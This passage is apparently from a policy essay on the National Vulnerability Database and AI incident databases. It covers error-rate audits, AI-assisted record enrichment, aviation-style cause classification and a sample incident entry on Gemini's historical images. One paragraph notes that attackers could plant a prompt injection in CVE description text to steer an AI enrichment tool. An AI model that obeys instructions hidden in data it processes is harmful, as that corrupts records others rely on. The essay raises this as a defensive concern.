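Audits are the obvious way to fix errors already in a database. Nong and colleagues' audit gave the NVD a list of wrong weakness labels to correct. An audit of AI records could be much smaller. If reviewers checked a random sample of 400 and found 12 wrong labels, the true error rate would probably be between 1.7% and 5.2%, a better estimate than anyone has now. To show that the rate had fallen from 3% to 2%, they would need to check nearly 4,000 records a year. For hosted products, reviewers would often have to answer "cannot tell", and the share of such answers would also be worth publishing.

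The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) set out to assess whether NIST's processes are effective and sustainable. The evaluation found significant failures in operations and governance, according to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Better management could shorten the backlog, but readers also need to know how often the finished records are wrong.

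In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, including whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes a revision already under way to the format for product names, partly to make it work better for hardware. The new format could reduce mismatches, but AI services will remain hard to identify unless it can also describe a product that changes without a new version number.

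The other project, V-etalon, uses AI to help with enrichment and could fill many of the fields that NIST's analysts now leave blank. But NIST bases enrichment on public information, so V-etalon will probably lack the same facts that human analysts lack. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum gave further reasons for caution. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact weakness type. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that the models rate severity better when they answer each CVSS question separately than when they produce a score directly.

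*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that AI could generate wrong product names and version ranges on a large scale, and that models trained on earlier machine-made labels could compound the errors. Attackers can also influence the text of a CVE description, so a description could contain a prompt injection aimed at the enrichment tool. The post calls for published error rates, a label showing whether a person reviewed each machine-made entry, and an appeals process with a deadline. The review labels would help auditors decide which entries to check first. Appeals would help projects such as SQLite, whose lead developer complained that it was hard to get false records removed.

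NIST can't make all these changes alone, because CNAs write the original records. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply to NIST by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, therefore proposes structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem.

### How aviation separates facts from causes

Air accident investigators publish early without guessing at the cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board usually issues a preliminary report describing what happened within about a month of the accident. The final report, often a year or more later, separates the facts from the analysis and ends with a "probable cause". US law bars the use of the Board's report in civil suits for damages, although courts can admit the investigators' factual reports. This helps separate finding causes from assigning responsibility.

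Ezell and colleagues describe a system used in aviation that classifies causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, supervision and the organisation. In the case of Grok's remarks about South Africa, the unsafe act would be the unauthorised edit, while the review process that failed to stop it would belong to the higher levels. An entry that gave only "system prompt" as the cause would miss this distinction.

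Incident databases can't copy everything about air accident investigation. The AIID's editors work from news reports, without the flight recorders and legal powers to obtain evidence that air accident investigators have. There are also far too many AI incidents to investigate each one for a year. But the databases could separate facts from causes just by adding a field. The editor of Incident 645 could then have put the theory about training in that field, where it would be easy to replace, instead of in the title.

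### A worked entry

Editors who suggest a cause in an entry should also say how sure they are, using ratings with fixed meanings. "High" could mean that outsiders have reproduced the failure and stopped it by changing one layer, as anyone can with the redis-py bug. "Moderate" could mean that the developer has named the layer and other evidence fits, as with Grok's remarks about South Africa. "Low" would cover inferences from ambiguous statements or from similar products.

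Under those definitions, an entry on Gemini's historical pictures might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | In February 2024, Gemini drew America's founding fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google acknowledged the problem and paused the feature. |
| Suspected layer | A step that rewrote users' requests before they reached the image model. Training remains possible. |
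| Evidence | Google said it had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people. Ars Technica reported signs that Gemini added terms to requests, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E 2. Neither source provides the text that reached the image model. |
| Confidence | High for the behaviour, low for the layer. |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |

The entry leaves out Gemini's refusals and written answers, which need their own entries. If Google released the text that reached the image model, the editor could compare it with what users had typed. If words had been added, the editor could raise the confidence in the suspected layer. If the text matched, the editor would suspect training instead.

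Editors should update the last field whenever they look for new evidence, even if they find none, so that readers can tell how recent the search was.
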